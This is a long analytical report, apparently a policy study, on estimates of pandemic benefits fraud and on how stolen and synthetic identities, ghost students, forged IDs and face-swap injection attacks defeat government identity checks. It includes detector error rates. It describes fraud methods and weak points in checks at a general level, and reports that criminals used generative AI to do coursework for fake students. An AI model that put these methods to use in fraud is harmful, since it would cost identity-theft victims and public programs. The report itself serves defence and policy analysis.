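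Two House committees, then under Democratic chairs, repeatedly asked ID.me for its methodology, but the company could not supply one, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022). ID.me cited estimates by the Labor Department's inspector general and by Arizona, California and Michigan, but all of these came out after Hall's statement and none supported his total. It also cited a $357 billion estimate from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but Heritage had used ID.me's $400 billion figure to reach it.

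A company spokesman said it was "premature" to call the estimate baseless, Federal News Network reported. Taylor defended it again in 2024, in testimony that he said gave his own views. He argued that ID.me could see patterns across 27 states at once, and that official counts ran low because 60 percent of states had failed to file required reports on fraudulent payments early in the pandemic. The missing reports are a good reason to distrust the totals that states reported, but a weaker objection to GAO's range, because GAO examined payments itself. The $400 billion estimate is about three times the top of that range.

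### Checking Social Security numbers

The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), a group of federal inspectors general that Congress set up in March 2020, examined how many successful applicants gave a Social Security number that did not match their other details. It published the results in its June 2025 *Fraud Prevention Alert*. Its analysts randomly sampled 662,000 records from 67.5 million funded applications. The sample included 256,000 records from EIDL, 256,000 from PPP and 150,000 from the pandemic unemployment programs. The analysts sent each applicant's name, Social Security number and, where they had it, date of birth to the Social Security Administration, which replied in less than a week.

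The agency could not fully match 23,854 of the records, or 3.6 percent. In 18,931 cases the number was real but belonged to a different name. In 2,783 the date of birth was wrong, and in 2,130 the number had never been issued. Another 10 failed for other reasons. PRAC then used bootstrap sampling, which repeatedly draws records at random from the sample, replacing each one after it is drawn, to estimate how much the results vary. Where several owners shared a loan, the analysts gave each owner a separate record with an equal share of the money. They concluded that applicants had used 1.4 to 1.5 million suspect numbers to obtain about $79 billion: $55.8 billion from EIDL, $13.8 billion from PPP and $9.8 billion from unemployment programs.

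PRAC's claim that checks before payment could have saved the $79 billion is too strong, as its own caveats show. A nickname, a misspelling or a swapped first and last name can produce a mismatch, and name mismatches make up almost four-fifths of the suspect records. PRAC could not say what proportion were false alarms, because the Social Security Administration keeps its matching rules secret. An agency that rejected every mismatch would have turned away some honest people.

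Other gaps make the figure too low. PPP applicants did not have to give a date of birth, so 87 percent of the sampled PPP records had one fewer check. Another 11,514 people in the sample matched perfectly but had died, and PRAC left them out because it did not yet know whether they had died before applying. Most importantly, the test misses thieves who enter a real person's details correctly, because it detects only invented identities and stolen ones entered with errors.

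The check would have let agencies concentrate on about 4 percent of applications and pay the rest without extra delay. However, PRAC warned that the legal agreements needed to share Social Security data can take a long time to negotiate, and recommended that agencies sign them before the next emergency.

### Why the totals disagree

The figures cover different programs and count different things.

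| Figure | Source | Programs | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.3 billion | States' reports to May 2023 | Unemployment | Overpayments that states had identified as fraudulent |
| $45.7 billion | Labor Department inspector general | Unemployment | Potential fraud flagged in claims data |
| Over $60 billion | GAO, 2022 | Unemployment | A floor projected from the ordinary program's fraud rate |
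| $76 billion | Labor Department inspector general | Unemployment | Fraud projected from an 8.57% rate |
| $79 billion | PRAC, 2025 | Unemployment, PPP, EIDL | Payments tied to Social Security numbers that did not match |
| $100–135 billion | GAO, 2023 | Unemployment | Fraud projected from sampled payments and a model |
| $191 billion | Labor Department inspector general | Unemployment | All improper payments, including honest errors |
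| $200 billion | SBA inspector general | PPP ($64 billion), EIDL ($136 billion) | Potentially fraudulent loans |
| $400 billion | ID.me | Unemployment | No stated method |

The $5.3 billion figure is far below GAO's range mostly because it counts detected fraud, while GAO's range is a projection. States report a case only after they have investigated and decided it. PRAC's unemployment figure of $9.8 billion is also far below GAO's because a Social Security match detects only one kind of false information.

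Some of the figures overlap, so adding them up could count the same money twice. PRAC's $79 billion includes money that the inspectors general had already counted. GAO combines its unemployment range with the SBA inspector general's $200 billion to estimate losses of around $300 billion across the three programs. But the $200 billion is "potential" fraud, and it includes loans to real business owners who lied about their payroll as well as to impostors. There is no official estimate of how much of the $300 billion was identity fraud.

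State figures are even harder to combine, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that they differ too much in scope and method to produce a national total. Vermont officials said that as many as 90 percent of claims in some months were fraudulent, but the state may never have paid many of those claims. California had confirmed fraud in about 10 percent of its payments and was investigating another 17 percent.

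The Labor Department's annual improper payment rates allow a rough comparison of unemployment insurance before and after generative AI. The rate rose from 9.2 percent in fiscal 2020 to 18.9 percent in 2021 and 22.2 percent in 2022, then fell to 14.9 percent by 2025. The highest of these rates is for a fiscal year that ended two months before ChatGPT's release, which shows that the system could fail badly without generative AI. AI may still have had an effect since then, because the rate includes honest errors and the emergency programs have closed.

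### Who took the money

Foreign gangs committed some pandemic fraud, but not all of it. GAO's *Organized Fraud*, published in July 2025, found that 46 percent of 1,875 people convicted of pandemic fraud had faced conspiracy charges, which suggests that they worked with at least one other person. Convictions are a poor sample, because American police can arrest a shop owner in Ohio more easily than a gang leader abroad. Organized groups' share of the money could therefore be much higher than 46 percent.

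GAO describes three kinds of fraud group. Established criminal enterprises divide the work among cells, with one collecting stolen identities, another preparing and filing claims, and another laundering the proceeds. One example is Black Axe, a syndicate that originated in Nigeria and has local zones with their own treasurers and security officers. Other groups form around a program and depend on insiders, such as administrators and contractors, or on outside helpers, such as tax preparers. The smallest groups begin when someone learns of a way to commit fraud and recruits friends or relatives in exchange for a cut. All three kinds reuse identities and documents, and GAO notes that they favor the identities of dead or homeless people, which are less likely to be on lists of stolen identities.

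In a 2021 case that ProPublica described, federal prosecutors accused an aide to a Nigerian state governor of using stolen identities to file claims in 11 states, including more than 100 in Washington, and of taking over $350,000. He allegedly used variants of a single email address, which state systems treated as different people, and sent payments to online bank accounts or to "money mules", who pass stolen money on for a fee. Investigators said his account held more than 1,000 stolen tax returns. He pleaded not guilty at the time. His alleged Washington claims were a tiny share of the nearly 250,000 possible impostor claims, worth $1.1 billion, that the state's auditors counted.

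ProPublica reviewed more than 25 online forums where sellers offered stolen identities and guides to each state's system, and where users discussed which state to try next. New York faced a program that could fill out its application form repeatedly. F5, which sells protection against such programs, said other criminals hired workers in low-wage countries to type in fraudulent claims, which could cost less than writing and updating software. Some of those workers earned as little as five hundredths of a cent for each CAPTCHA they solved.

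By 2021, criminals could already file fraudulent applications in bulk, the first thing one would expect AI to help them do. GAO reported in 2025 that groups now use AI as well as bots to submit large numbers of applications within minutes, leaving reviewers less time for each document. Officials gave GAO no count of such cases, and bots alone could explain much of what they saw. The officials also said that these tools may let one person operate at the level of an organized group. If so, the main change since the pandemic may be in who can commit fraud on this scale, more than in how quickly existing gangs work.

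### How little came back

By May 2023, states had identified $55.8 billion in unemployment overpayments of all kinds and recovered $6.8 billion. For fraud alone, they had identified $5.3 billion and recovered $1.2 billion, which is 23 percent of the identified fraud but only about 1 percent of the fraud GAO estimates. States recovered a smaller share in the pandemic programs than in the ordinary one. Bagdoyan put the recovery rate for the pandemic programs at 6 percent of the fraud that states had reported, and at 4 percent for PUA.

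Identity fraud explains much of this, since the state has no real claimant to bill and the money has often moved through several accounts. States also had little reason to pursue the money, because recovery takes staff time and whatever they got back from the federal programs went to the federal government, as Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023) explained. Republicans in Congress proposed letting states keep 25 percent of what they recovered, and the House passed a bill on recoveries in May 2023.

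A Justice Department task force reported in April 2024 that it had seized or obtained the forfeiture of more than $1.4 billion, less than half a percent of GAO's $300 billion figure for the three programs. Courts have ordered most convicted defendants to pay restitution, but an order doesn't guarantee payment. In 2022, Congress extended the time limit for prosecuting PPP and EIDL fraud to ten years, but as of April 2025 it had not done the same for unemployment fraud.

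Recoveries have continued since the 2023 count, and Maryland's total reached $1.02 billion in November 2026, according to The Baltimore Focal's *Maryland Claws Back $8.39 Million in Pandemic Unemployment Fraud* (2026). That is close to what all the states together had reported recovering from fraud by May 2023, so either recoveries have grown a great deal or Maryland counts them more broadly. Even if states recovered several billion dollars more, nearly all of the estimated loss would remain, so a benefits agency effectively loses the money it fails to stop before payment.

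## Stolen, synthetic and fictitious applicants

Agencies recover so little of what they pay to impostors that the most important records are those that could expose a false applicant before payment. Which records can do this depends on which part of the application is false. In stolen-identity fraud, someone applies as a real person without that person's knowledge. A synthetic identity uses some real details to create a person who does not exist. Criminals can use either kind of identity to create a ghost student, who enrolls at a college only to collect financial aid, often through automated software. A real person can also apply under their own name and lie about whether they qualify.

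If the agency runs each check and the records are accurate, the results should look like this:

| Check | Stolen identity | Synthetic identity | Real person who lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number against name | Passes if the thief has the right details | Fails, because the number belongs to someone else or to nobody | Passes |
| Death records | Fails only if the victim has died | Fails only if the number's owner has died | Passes |
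| Wage records | Passes if the victim earned enough | Fails, unless a fake employer reported wages | Fails if the lie is about wages |
| Face against photo ID | Fails without a good forgery | Fails without a good forgery | Passes |

A ghost student gets the same results in identity checks as the identity behind it, but the college can also look at whether the student attends and hands in work.

Ordinary scripts could already fill in forms in bulk, as one did in New York during the pandemic. Unlike a script, generative AI can write a different life story for every applicant, answer an unexpected letter, do homework or produce a face. A large number of applications is therefore weak evidence of generative AI, and applicants who keep answering letters or doing coursework are better evidence.

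### A real person's stolen identity

Murat Mayor is a 58-year-old business analyst with a Ph.D. When he and his son, a high school senior, tried to apply for federal student aid, they found existing accounts in their names with applications to several community colleges, Good Morning America reported. A Social Security match would not have caught the fraud, though the application in Murat Mayor's name would have looked odd beside a record of his degrees. They discovered the fraud only because they applied for aid themselves.

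Other victims find out about the fraud when the debt appears. *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026) describes Tony Rice, a cybersecurity professional in Wisconsin, who learned about a month after the loan began that somebody had enrolled in college as him and applied for roughly $10,000 in loans. He worried that the missed payments would damage his credit.

Stolen identities are still cheap. Maimon (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. David Maimon* that a complete package of someone's details can cost only a few dollars. He is a criminologist at Georgia State University and heads fraud research at SentiLink, which sells fraud detection. His team collects evidence directly from the online channels where criminals trade.

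At the same hearing in July 2026, Jordan Burris of Socure, another company that sells fraud detection, said that criminals who target government programs steal a real identity almost four times as often as they invent one. In *Written Testimony of Jordan Burris* (2026), he explains that a real identity gives them access to that person's existing benefits. He described one ring that made more than 60 attacks on several government programs in about five weeks, using victims from eight states, and an unrelated ring that filed 36 applications over four months. Both combined stolen details with invented contact information. One person could have typed all of these applications, since even the busier ring averaged about two a day, and Burris does not say that either ring used AI.

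Generative AI helps a thief most when an agency asks for more than data, such as a driver's license or a video. Maimon found tutorials for tax refund fraud that combine a stolen identity with an AI-made driver's license and a face-swapped video. The tutorials are direct evidence that criminals promote these methods to one another, but the people who write and sell them have a reason to exaggerate how well the methods work. In data published by the World Economic Forum (2025), AI-assisted forgeries made up 2 percent of fake documents in 2025, up from zero the year before, though investigators may have missed the best forgeries.

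### Synthetic identities suit credit better than benefits

People who work on fraud often describe synthetic identities as the main new threat. SC Media's *Synthetic ID fraud surges 8x as AI fuels deception* reports that they grew eightfold in 2025 and now make up 11 percent of reported fraud, according to LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud detection. The figures come from the company's analysis of 116 billion online transactions worldwide and are weak evidence about public benefits in particular. People who commit fraud under their own names account for a much larger share, 38.3 percent, according to LexisNexis's *First-Party Fraud and the Intent Gap*.

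Synthetic identities work so well against lenders because each lender adds to a file that makes the next one more confident, so the criminal profits from waiting. A criminal might combine a child's Social Security number with a false name and a new address. Thieves like children's numbers because nobody will notice the misuse for years, according to the Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025). The criminal then opens an account and makes ordinary-looking transactions for a while, which increases the credit available. *What Is Real?*, from the Federal Reserve's FedPayments Improvement program, calls this maturing the account.

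Waiting helps much less with an unemployment claim. The state looks for wages that an employer reported, and the invented person has none. A criminal can get around this by creating a fictitious employer that reports wages, but that takes more work than buying a real worker's details. The Social Security number would also fail a check against Social Security records, because it belongs to a child with another name. A program that checks either record before paying should therefore stop most synthetic identities.

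The pandemic programs offer a rough test because they often paid without using these records. Synthetic identities should be among the mismatched Social Security numbers that PRAC counted, and in the unemployment programs those mismatches accounted for less than a tenth of GAO's lowest fraud estimate. So invented applicants were probably a small part of the problem even when people could vouch for themselves. They may have mattered more in the disaster loan program, where the same Social Security number check flagged far more money.

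Prices also favor stolen identities over synthetic ones for unemployment fraud. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that complete synthetic identities start at about $200 on dark web marketplaces. That may be worth paying to get past a bank's checks on new customers, but for one unemployment claim, a stolen identity is a better buy because it sells for a few dollars and passes the Social Security match. Identity theft persists in finance too. SentiLink's *Identity Theft Hit a Record 6.12% of Applications in Early 2026* (2026) reports the highest rate the company has recorded in financial applications, although the number of attempts had fallen since the winter.

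Synthetic identities are still a danger where applicants declare their own eligibility and nobody checks it. The Boston Fed says criminals used them to obtain pandemic benefits and loans, then moved to bank accounts when that money ran out. Maimon lists them among the identities criminals use to apply for student aid.

According to the Boston Fed, generative AI can make an invented person more believable, for instance by creating records of equally invented parents. Such records would help convince a loan officer or caseworker who reads the file, but they can't change the name that the Social Security Administration has on record for a Social Security number. The Boston Fed and FedPayments Improvement both describe what criminals can do with AI, but neither gives a case or a count from a benefits program.

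### The ring that made 24,148 identities

Burris told Congress that one ring bought 340 internet domains, used generative AI to create 24,148 synthetic identities, and submitted 35,894 applications to government and commercial targets, all within roughly 30 days. The ring filed many of these applications less than 48 hours after creating the identity used.

That is about 1,200 applications a day. Blake reports that a person may need 20 to 30 minutes to complete a student aid application. At that rate, the ring would have needed 75 to 110 people typing full time for a month. It almost certainly used software, but a form-filling script would have been enough.

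Burris took the case from *Fraudsters are Changing Playbooks* (2026), a report by the company Socure, which dates it to May and June 2025. The report presents the case as an example of what AI has made possible, but also credits automation and bulk domain purchases. It does not explain how Socure's researchers established that the ring used generative AI. The ring could have produced tens of thousands of email addresses and paired them with names without it.

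It is also unclear whether all the identities were synthetic, meaning that they belonged to no real person. In the same report, Socure describes "identity farms" that combine a real name, birth date and Social Security number with email addresses and phone numbers the criminals control. In its example, one Social Security number and one address in Kerrville, Texas, appeared on 20 applications in eight days, nearly all under the same name but with a new email address almost every time. Most people would call that a stolen identity. If many of the 24,148 identities are like this, a Social Security match would catch far fewer of them than the word "synthetic" suggests.

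Burris does not say how many of the 35,894 applications went to government programs, or how many succeeded. All 20 applications in the Kerrville example went to financial companies. He also described a ring that carried out 38,241 transactions at 465 organizations in 90 days, and one fake phone number that appeared on 987 applications from 207 synthetic identities in 25 states. The phone number scheme took very little sophistication, since the criminals kept reusing the same number.

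Socure sells the kind of screening that Burris recommended to Congress, so outside confirmation of its counts would be useful. The counts are plausible, because Socure screens applications for thousands of customers and can see a fraud ring that any one of them would miss. They are good evidence that criminals can now launch bulk attacks within days of preparing them, but the evidence that generative AI is the reason is much weaker.

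### Ghost students

Unlike unemployment insurance, student aid goes first to a college, which takes out tuition and fees and sends the student the rest for living costs. Community colleges are attractive targets, probably because their tuition is low and they admit almost everyone. Criminals call this kind of fraud "Pell Running", after the Pell Grant for low-income students. Maimon found Telegram channels that publish customer reviews and sell identities prepared for it, often bundled with fabricated high school transcripts.

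The best-known figures come from a December 2025 press release in which the U.S. Department of Education (2025) reported that the government had paid nearly $90 million in student aid to fraudsters. More than $30 million went to dead people and more than $40 million to companies using bots disguised as students. The department did not break down the remaining amount, which is up to $20 million. Checking death records before payment should have stopped about a third of the total, whether or not the criminals had used AI.

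In the same press release, the department uses the term "AI bots" only for the fraud it says it prevented, worth more than $1 billion. For the $40 million it paid, it says only "bots", which could mean simple scripts. The department blamed the Biden administration for verifying the identity of less than 1 percent of students. When it began wider checks in June 2025, it flagged almost 150,000 suspect identities in the first week. These were not confirmed as fraud, so it isn't possible to say how many belonged to honest students.

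The problem is larger at California's 116 community colleges, which identified 31.4 percent of their 2024 applications as fraudulent, according to the ABC News figures that Blake cites. The losses were about $3 million in state money and $10 million in federal money. The percentage counts attempts to enroll, which come before any payment, so it mainly measures how easy it is to apply. Even when no money is paid, a fake student can take a seat that a real one needs.

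Federal totals for ghost-student fraud vary with what officials count. The Education Department's inspector general has uncovered more than $350 million over five years, according to The Week's *‘Ghost students’ are stealing millions in student aid*, and an official in that office said this covers only what the office knows about and has adjudicated. The FBI has identified more than $32 million in losses from schemes like the ones it is now investigating and thinks the true total is substantially higher, according to TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026).

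The Education Department has also identified more than 830,000 potentially fraudulent aid accounts. Blake reports that $130 million was stolen, but TechSpot describes that figure as the Justice Department's estimate of the losses if every account were false. The $130 million averages about $157 per account. One defendant in the same investigation allegedly received more than 700 refunds worth $1.44 million, or roughly $2,000 each. If that amount is typical, only about one account in 13 produced a refund.

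Federal prosecutors charged the defendant and four others in October 2026 in an effort they call Operation Ghostbusters. According to TechSpot, the criminals bought personal data and preferred people who had gone straight from high school to work. These people have no college record, so the Education Department has nothing to compare with the application. Their Social Security numbers match, and they do not appear in death records because they are alive.

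Once a fake student has enrolled, the main obstacle to the fraud is the college's own records, and generative AI helps criminals get past it in ways that scripts could not. Officials said the criminals used it to fill out applications, complete coursework and, in some cases, make it look as though somebody was attending online classes. Assistant Attorney General Colin McDonald said, "It looks like the ghost student is actually completing the class." Instructors then have no reason to drop the student for inactivity.

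This is the best evidence so far that criminals used generative AI to obtain a public benefit. Investigators traced the accounts and the money themselves, and the scheme they describe requires something that can write. But the charges remain allegations, and officials did not say how many of the fake students used AI for coursework or how long it kept them enrolled.

Student aid fraud is also older than these tools. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, a Texas professor admitted to using other people's identities to submit more than 100 false applications over about five years. SecurityWeek reported that prosecutors indicted a man accused of leading a Texas ring that used stolen identities to seek $1.5 million in aid.

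### Real people who lie about eligibility

Since May 2026, Maimon's team has seen social media posts promoting "SBA sauce", slang for instructions and templates that help people fraudulently get loans backed by the Small Business Administration. A buyer with a real name and Social Security number might learn how to create a business, invent its payroll records and write false financial statements. Some sellers prepare the whole application for a share of the loan.

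Tax returns, payroll systems and state wage databases could expose most of this fraud, since an invented payroll has no matching tax payments. Maimon calls self-attestation, where agencies accept applicants' own statements about their income or work, the biggest weakness that criminals exploited in pandemic unemployment insurance and the Paycheck Protection Program. Catching the fraud then depends on whether an agency has the legal access and time to check the records.

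Generative AI could replace the seller of templates. It can give someone who knows nothing about accounting a business plan, a consistent set of invoices and draft replies to the lender's questions. Maimon does not say that the sellers he found use generative AI.

Socure published research in October 2026 on whether AI is drawing ordinary consumers into fraud. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) reports that AI appears to be expanding fraud by consumers, who are targeting more businesses and using genuine identities that traditional checks accept. This would be a serious change for benefits agencies, because far more people have their own identity than have the skills or contacts to steal one.

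But the research is about businesses, which many people were already cheating. In an earlier Socure survey, more than a third of respondents admitted to some kind of fraud under their own name, which includes asking for a refund on a delivery that had arrived. LexisNexis found that such fraud rose only from 35.9 to 38.3 percent of reported cases between its last two annual reports. If AI had created a wave of new offenders, one would expect a larger rise. People may also be more reluctant to lie to a government that can prosecute them than to a shop, and the government can look up their wages. It is reasonable to expect some spillover into benefits fraud, but no one has measured it.

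### What AI does to the cost of a claim

In the clearest comparison of the cost per claim before and after automation, Blake says software can submit a student aid application within seconds, while a person may need 20 to 30 minutes. At a wage of $15 an hour, that saves $5 to $7.50 per application. Burris said that creating a synthetic identity with a convincing pattern of behavior once took a skilled criminal days but now takes minutes and costs close to "pocket change". He gave no measurements.

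A saving of $7.50 is small next to a refund of about $2,000, so it matters mainly because it lets one person file more applications. Filing more applications doesn't require generative AI, since ordinary scripts submit forms just as quickly.

AI probably saves criminals more time on coursework than on applications. TechSpot mentions one person who received more than $1 million through over 300 fake student accounts. Filling in 300 applications by hand at 25 minutes each would take 125 hours. If each fake student also had to do 20 hours of coursework before the refund arrived, that would take another 6,000 hours, or about three people working full time for a year. If AI does the coursework for a few dollars per student, one person can run the whole operation. The 20 hours are a guess, and some colleges may pay refunds before requiring much work, in which case AI would save much less time.

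The same reasoning applies to any program that relies on claimants' effort to keep out people who aren't serious, such as one that requires a weekly account of a job search. Criminals used to need labor to meet such requirements, and now they may need hardly any. They still need somewhere to send the money. According to the Justice Department, dozens of Americans opened bank accounts for the student aid network. The network had to recruit each of them, and investigators could find them.

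## Forged documents and deepfake faces in remote identity checks

A thief can file a claim in someone else's name using stolen details. If the agency also asks for a driver's license and a selfie, he needs a picture of a license with the victim's details on it and a face that matches the license photo. He can put his own photo on a forged license and take the selfie himself, or keep the victim's photo and imitate the victim in the selfie. The argument that AI favors attackers depends on generative AI now doing this well enough to pass the checks agencies rely on. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption many times in laboratories, but there is much less evidence from agencies.

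A thief who puts his own photo on a forged license can pass the selfie check because his face matches the card, so the agency has to notice that the license is forged. He can't do this often, because an agency that compares selfies across claims would find the same man applying under 50 names. AI can remove that limit by giving every claim a different face, so it probably helps a gang that files hundreds of claims more than it helps one careful impostor.

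### Showing the camera a fake, or replacing its picture

In a presentation attack, the criminal puts a forged card, a screen or a mask in front of a real camera. In an injection attack, he feeds a forged image or video into the verification system in place of the camera's picture. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, explains that a physical fake leaves traces in the photograph. Printers lay ink down in dots, screens produce wavy interference patterns when photographed, and paper reflects light differently from a plastic card. Detectors that look for these traces find nothing in an injected image, because the forger never printed or displayed anything.

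Liveness checks have a similar gap. Many look for signs that the camera is filming a flat image, a rubber mask or a recording. An injected video can show a real person moving in real time, with software replacing his face with the victim's. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* that live face-swapping software copies the movements of the person using it. When he turns his head as instructed, the victim's face turns too, so he will pass a check that only confirms the movement.

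The international standard for testing these systems covers presentation attacks, but Firc and colleagues note that it doesn't cover injection through a virtual camera, which is software that a computer treats as a webcam. A company could therefore advertise a good result under that standard without having tested injection. A European standard for identity proofing now requires independent testing against injected faces, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026).

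### What image generators get wrong

*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested whether publicly available image generators could create an identity card from scratch, place a clean card design into a realistic photograph, replace a portrait and add text. The results usually had the right layout and colors, but the details were wrong. Tiny security lettering became unreadable or distorted, and patterns that should run behind the portrait turned into smooth, uniform areas. Portraits that were supposed to look laser-engraved looked like ordinary gray photos. The generators also often altered parts of the card they were not asked to change.

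He concludes that generators imitate a document's appearance but not the traces that manufacturing leaves on a real one, and that they pose a limited threat to any system that examines material and texture. His conclusion rests on one expert's inspection of selected examples, and he gives no counts. He also used the generators without modification, so a skilled forger who corrected the output by hand might do better. He did not test any of the images on a working verification system.

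These flaws protect an agency only if its checks look for them and the photograph shows them. Some security features, such as inks that glow under ultraviolet light and raised surfaces, can only be examined with the card in hand. A sharp phone photo can still show fine printing, but blur, bad light and compression hide it on genuine and forged cards alike. An agency that accepts blurred photos loses the evidence Vinogradov relies on, but refusing them turns away honest people with old phones. He draws on guidance from Singapore's central bank to suggest asking for a short video of the applicant tilting the card, because a hologram should change with the angle.

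Vinogradov thinks some commercial platforms check little beyond a document's general appearance, because manipulated documents have got past them. By contrast, Cruz Cain told Congress that Login.gov's contractor reviews a license's security features and looks for tampering. She did not report how often that review catches a good forgery, so it is unclear whether Vinogradov's finding applies to Login.gov.

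### What detectors make of forged cards

Das and colleagues tested whether software accepts fake ID cards. They used generative editing to make 140 synthetic cards based on public reference designs for European and Indian documents. They printed the cards on plastic and photographed each one with four devices, producing 560 images of fakes, and added 136 images of genuine cards. They ran nine publicly available models that had not seen these images or the designs of the fakes. Four were general-purpose AI models from OpenAI and Google that can read images, and the other five were built on methods from forgery and image research.

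The standard measure in this field is the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), the share of fakes that a system accepts as genuine. It equals 100 percent minus recall. The counterpart to APCER is the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), the share of genuine cards that the system rejects, which is the false positive rate.

| Model | Fakes accepted, default setting | Genuine cards rejected, default setting | Genuine cards rejected if only 1% of fakes get through |
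|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 17.6% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 2.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 5.9% | 78.2% |
| DINOv2 (fine-tuned) | 27.1% | 38.2% | 97.1% |
| Sunlight (forgery detector) | 25.0% | 61.8% | 94.1% |

At their default settings, the nine models accepted between 24 and 37 percent of the fakes. According to the survey's abstract, even the strongest models exceed 25 percent under "security-oriented operating conditions", but the detailed results give these rates for the default threshold. When Das and colleagues tightened the threshold so that only 1 percent of fakes got through, every model rejected more than 70 percent of the genuine cards. When they let 10 percent through, the best model, GPT-5, still rejected 26 percent of genuine cards.

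No agency could rely on any of these models alone, but the test probably makes detection look harder than it is for specialist companies. Das and colleagues report that in two competitions, models trained on companies' large private document collections did much better than models trained on public data. OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models than the ones tested. However, the researchers printed and photographed their fakes, so the images contained physical traces that an injected image would lack.

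In *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) tested four existing detectors on injected forgeries. To avoid tampering with legal documents, they designed fictitious ID cards in 13 styles and ten languages, using photos of real people. They printed 362 cards and captured each with two phones and an office scanner to produce the genuine images. To make the forgeries, they digitally swapped the faces or rewrote some of the personal details in those images. They set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 10 percent of the forgeries in a separate validation set.

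On the test images, the two best detectors accepted only 4 and 5 percent of the forgeries, but they rejected 48 and 62 percent of the genuine cards. The other two rejected more than 92 percent of genuine cards. (Korshunov and colleagues count a genuine card as the "positive" case, so their "false negatives" are genuine cards rejected, not forgeries missed.) The two best detectors had AUCs of about 0.94, so they separated forged from genuine cards well, but the threshold that suited the validation cards was wrong for test cards with new designs. An agency could have the same problem whenever a state redesigns its license.

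The overall rates also hide a large difference between kinds of forgery. The two best detectors caught nearly all the rewritten text but accepted 28 and 35 percent of the swapped faces, probably because the text edits left sharp edges while the face-swapping method blurred its edges into the background. An agency can check a rewritten name or birth date on a license against motor vehicle records. If a thief changes only the photo, the written details still match those records, and the image detectors are also more likely to miss the change.

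Carefully blended text can defeat image checks too. Das and colleagues describe a 2025 competition in which 26 teams tried to detect digitally altered documents, with 20,000 real IDs in one of the test sets. When the organizers changed small text fields and blended the edits into the background, no team's software could reliably locate the change. Misspelled or malformed lettering is also a poor clue on American documents. In 200 attempts at inserting text into cards, generators formed the characters correctly in 98 percent of English fields, compared with 12 percent of Chinese and 6 percent of Bengali ones. Vinogradov found text quality much less stable, but he judged whether the letters looked printed, while Das and colleagues judged only whether they had the right shapes.

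In one study in the survey, researchers grouped images of 20,448 Canadian IDs from real use by how similar they looked and found 276 physical forgeries, 222 of which the existing detectors had missed. The detectors' overall miss rate could be much lower than 80 percent, because the 276 are only the forgeries that grouping revealed, and the detectors may have caught many others. But the study shows that detectors in use miss some forgeries that can be found by comparing many documents at once.

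### The OnlyFake prosecution

The website OnlyFake sold images of fake passports and driver's licenses for about $15 each. According to Das and colleagues, police arrested its operator, who pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 documents worldwide. Vinogradov cites press reports that customers used such images to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and payment companies.

The OnlyFake case is the usual example of AI-made identity documents, and Das and colleagues describe the documents as AI-generated. Vinogradov doubts that the site relied mainly on AI. It advertised "neural networks", but he thinks it probably filled in ready-made templates with ordinary image editing and used AI, if at all, for portraits, signatures or blending. He found traces of standard editing software in sample images from a similar service. If he is right about OnlyFake, some companies accepted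 forgeries that a patient person could have made years earlier.

The price matters whichever account is true. At $15 each, 10,000 documents would bring in about $150,000, a small fraction of what the buyers could have stolen. A thief might pay $20 for a forged license and a stolen identity together. But there is no public count of how many of the 10,000 documents passed a check, and the reported successes were at private companies, not benefits agencies.

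In 2024 the FBI and the Treasury Department's financial crimes unit warned that criminals were using generative AI to alter or invent identity documents for bank and loan fraud. The warnings establish that the practice exists, but they are weaker evidence of how common it is. As noted earlier, AI-assisted forgeries made up 2 percent of detected fake documents in 2025, which suggests that most forgers were still using other methods.

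### Masks before deepfakes

People tried to beat video checks before convincing face-swapping software was easy to get. Krebs on Security (2021) published a picture of an applicant for unemployment benefits wearing a Halloween mask in a video interview with ID.me, which was verifying claimants for 15 states. Blake Hall, the company's chief executive, said disguises were not uncommon. About one user in nine needed an interview, either because they lacked a document or because something looked suspicious.

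Hall also described frauds in which the face was real, so even a perfect deepfake detector would not flag them. In some videos, nursing home residents sat in front of the camera while someone out of view spoke for them and held up their documents. One elderly applicant said he was there for prize money, because a scammer had told him he had won a sweepstakes. Other people lent their identity in exchange for a share of the benefits and planned to claim later that someone had stolen it.

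Hall was selling the service he described, and he could only describe the attempts his staff noticed. Still, his account is a useful baseline. Criminals already had several ways around a face check in 2021, some of which required only lying to a lonely person. AI adds a way that doesn't require finding a real person for every claim.

### Detecting a swapped face

*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested six open-source detectors on more than 500,000 face-swapped images, made from photos in three public collections using two popular methods. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.60, and the weakest had 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

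Even the best detector was unreliable. Its AUC was 0.96 against one face-swapping method but 0.76 against the other. When Pirogov and Artemev shrank the fake images, these scores fell to 0.39 and 0.34, which is worse than guessing, because the detector tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real photos. Another detector had an AUC of 0.99 on one photo collection and 0.49 on another. This sensitivity to picture quality would be a serious problem for an agency, which receives images from every kind of phone and internet connection.

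Both authors work for Sumsub, which sells identity verification and benefits if free detectors look weak. But they published their code and data, so anyone can repeat the test. The detectors they tested are several years old, and none was designed specifically for identity checks.

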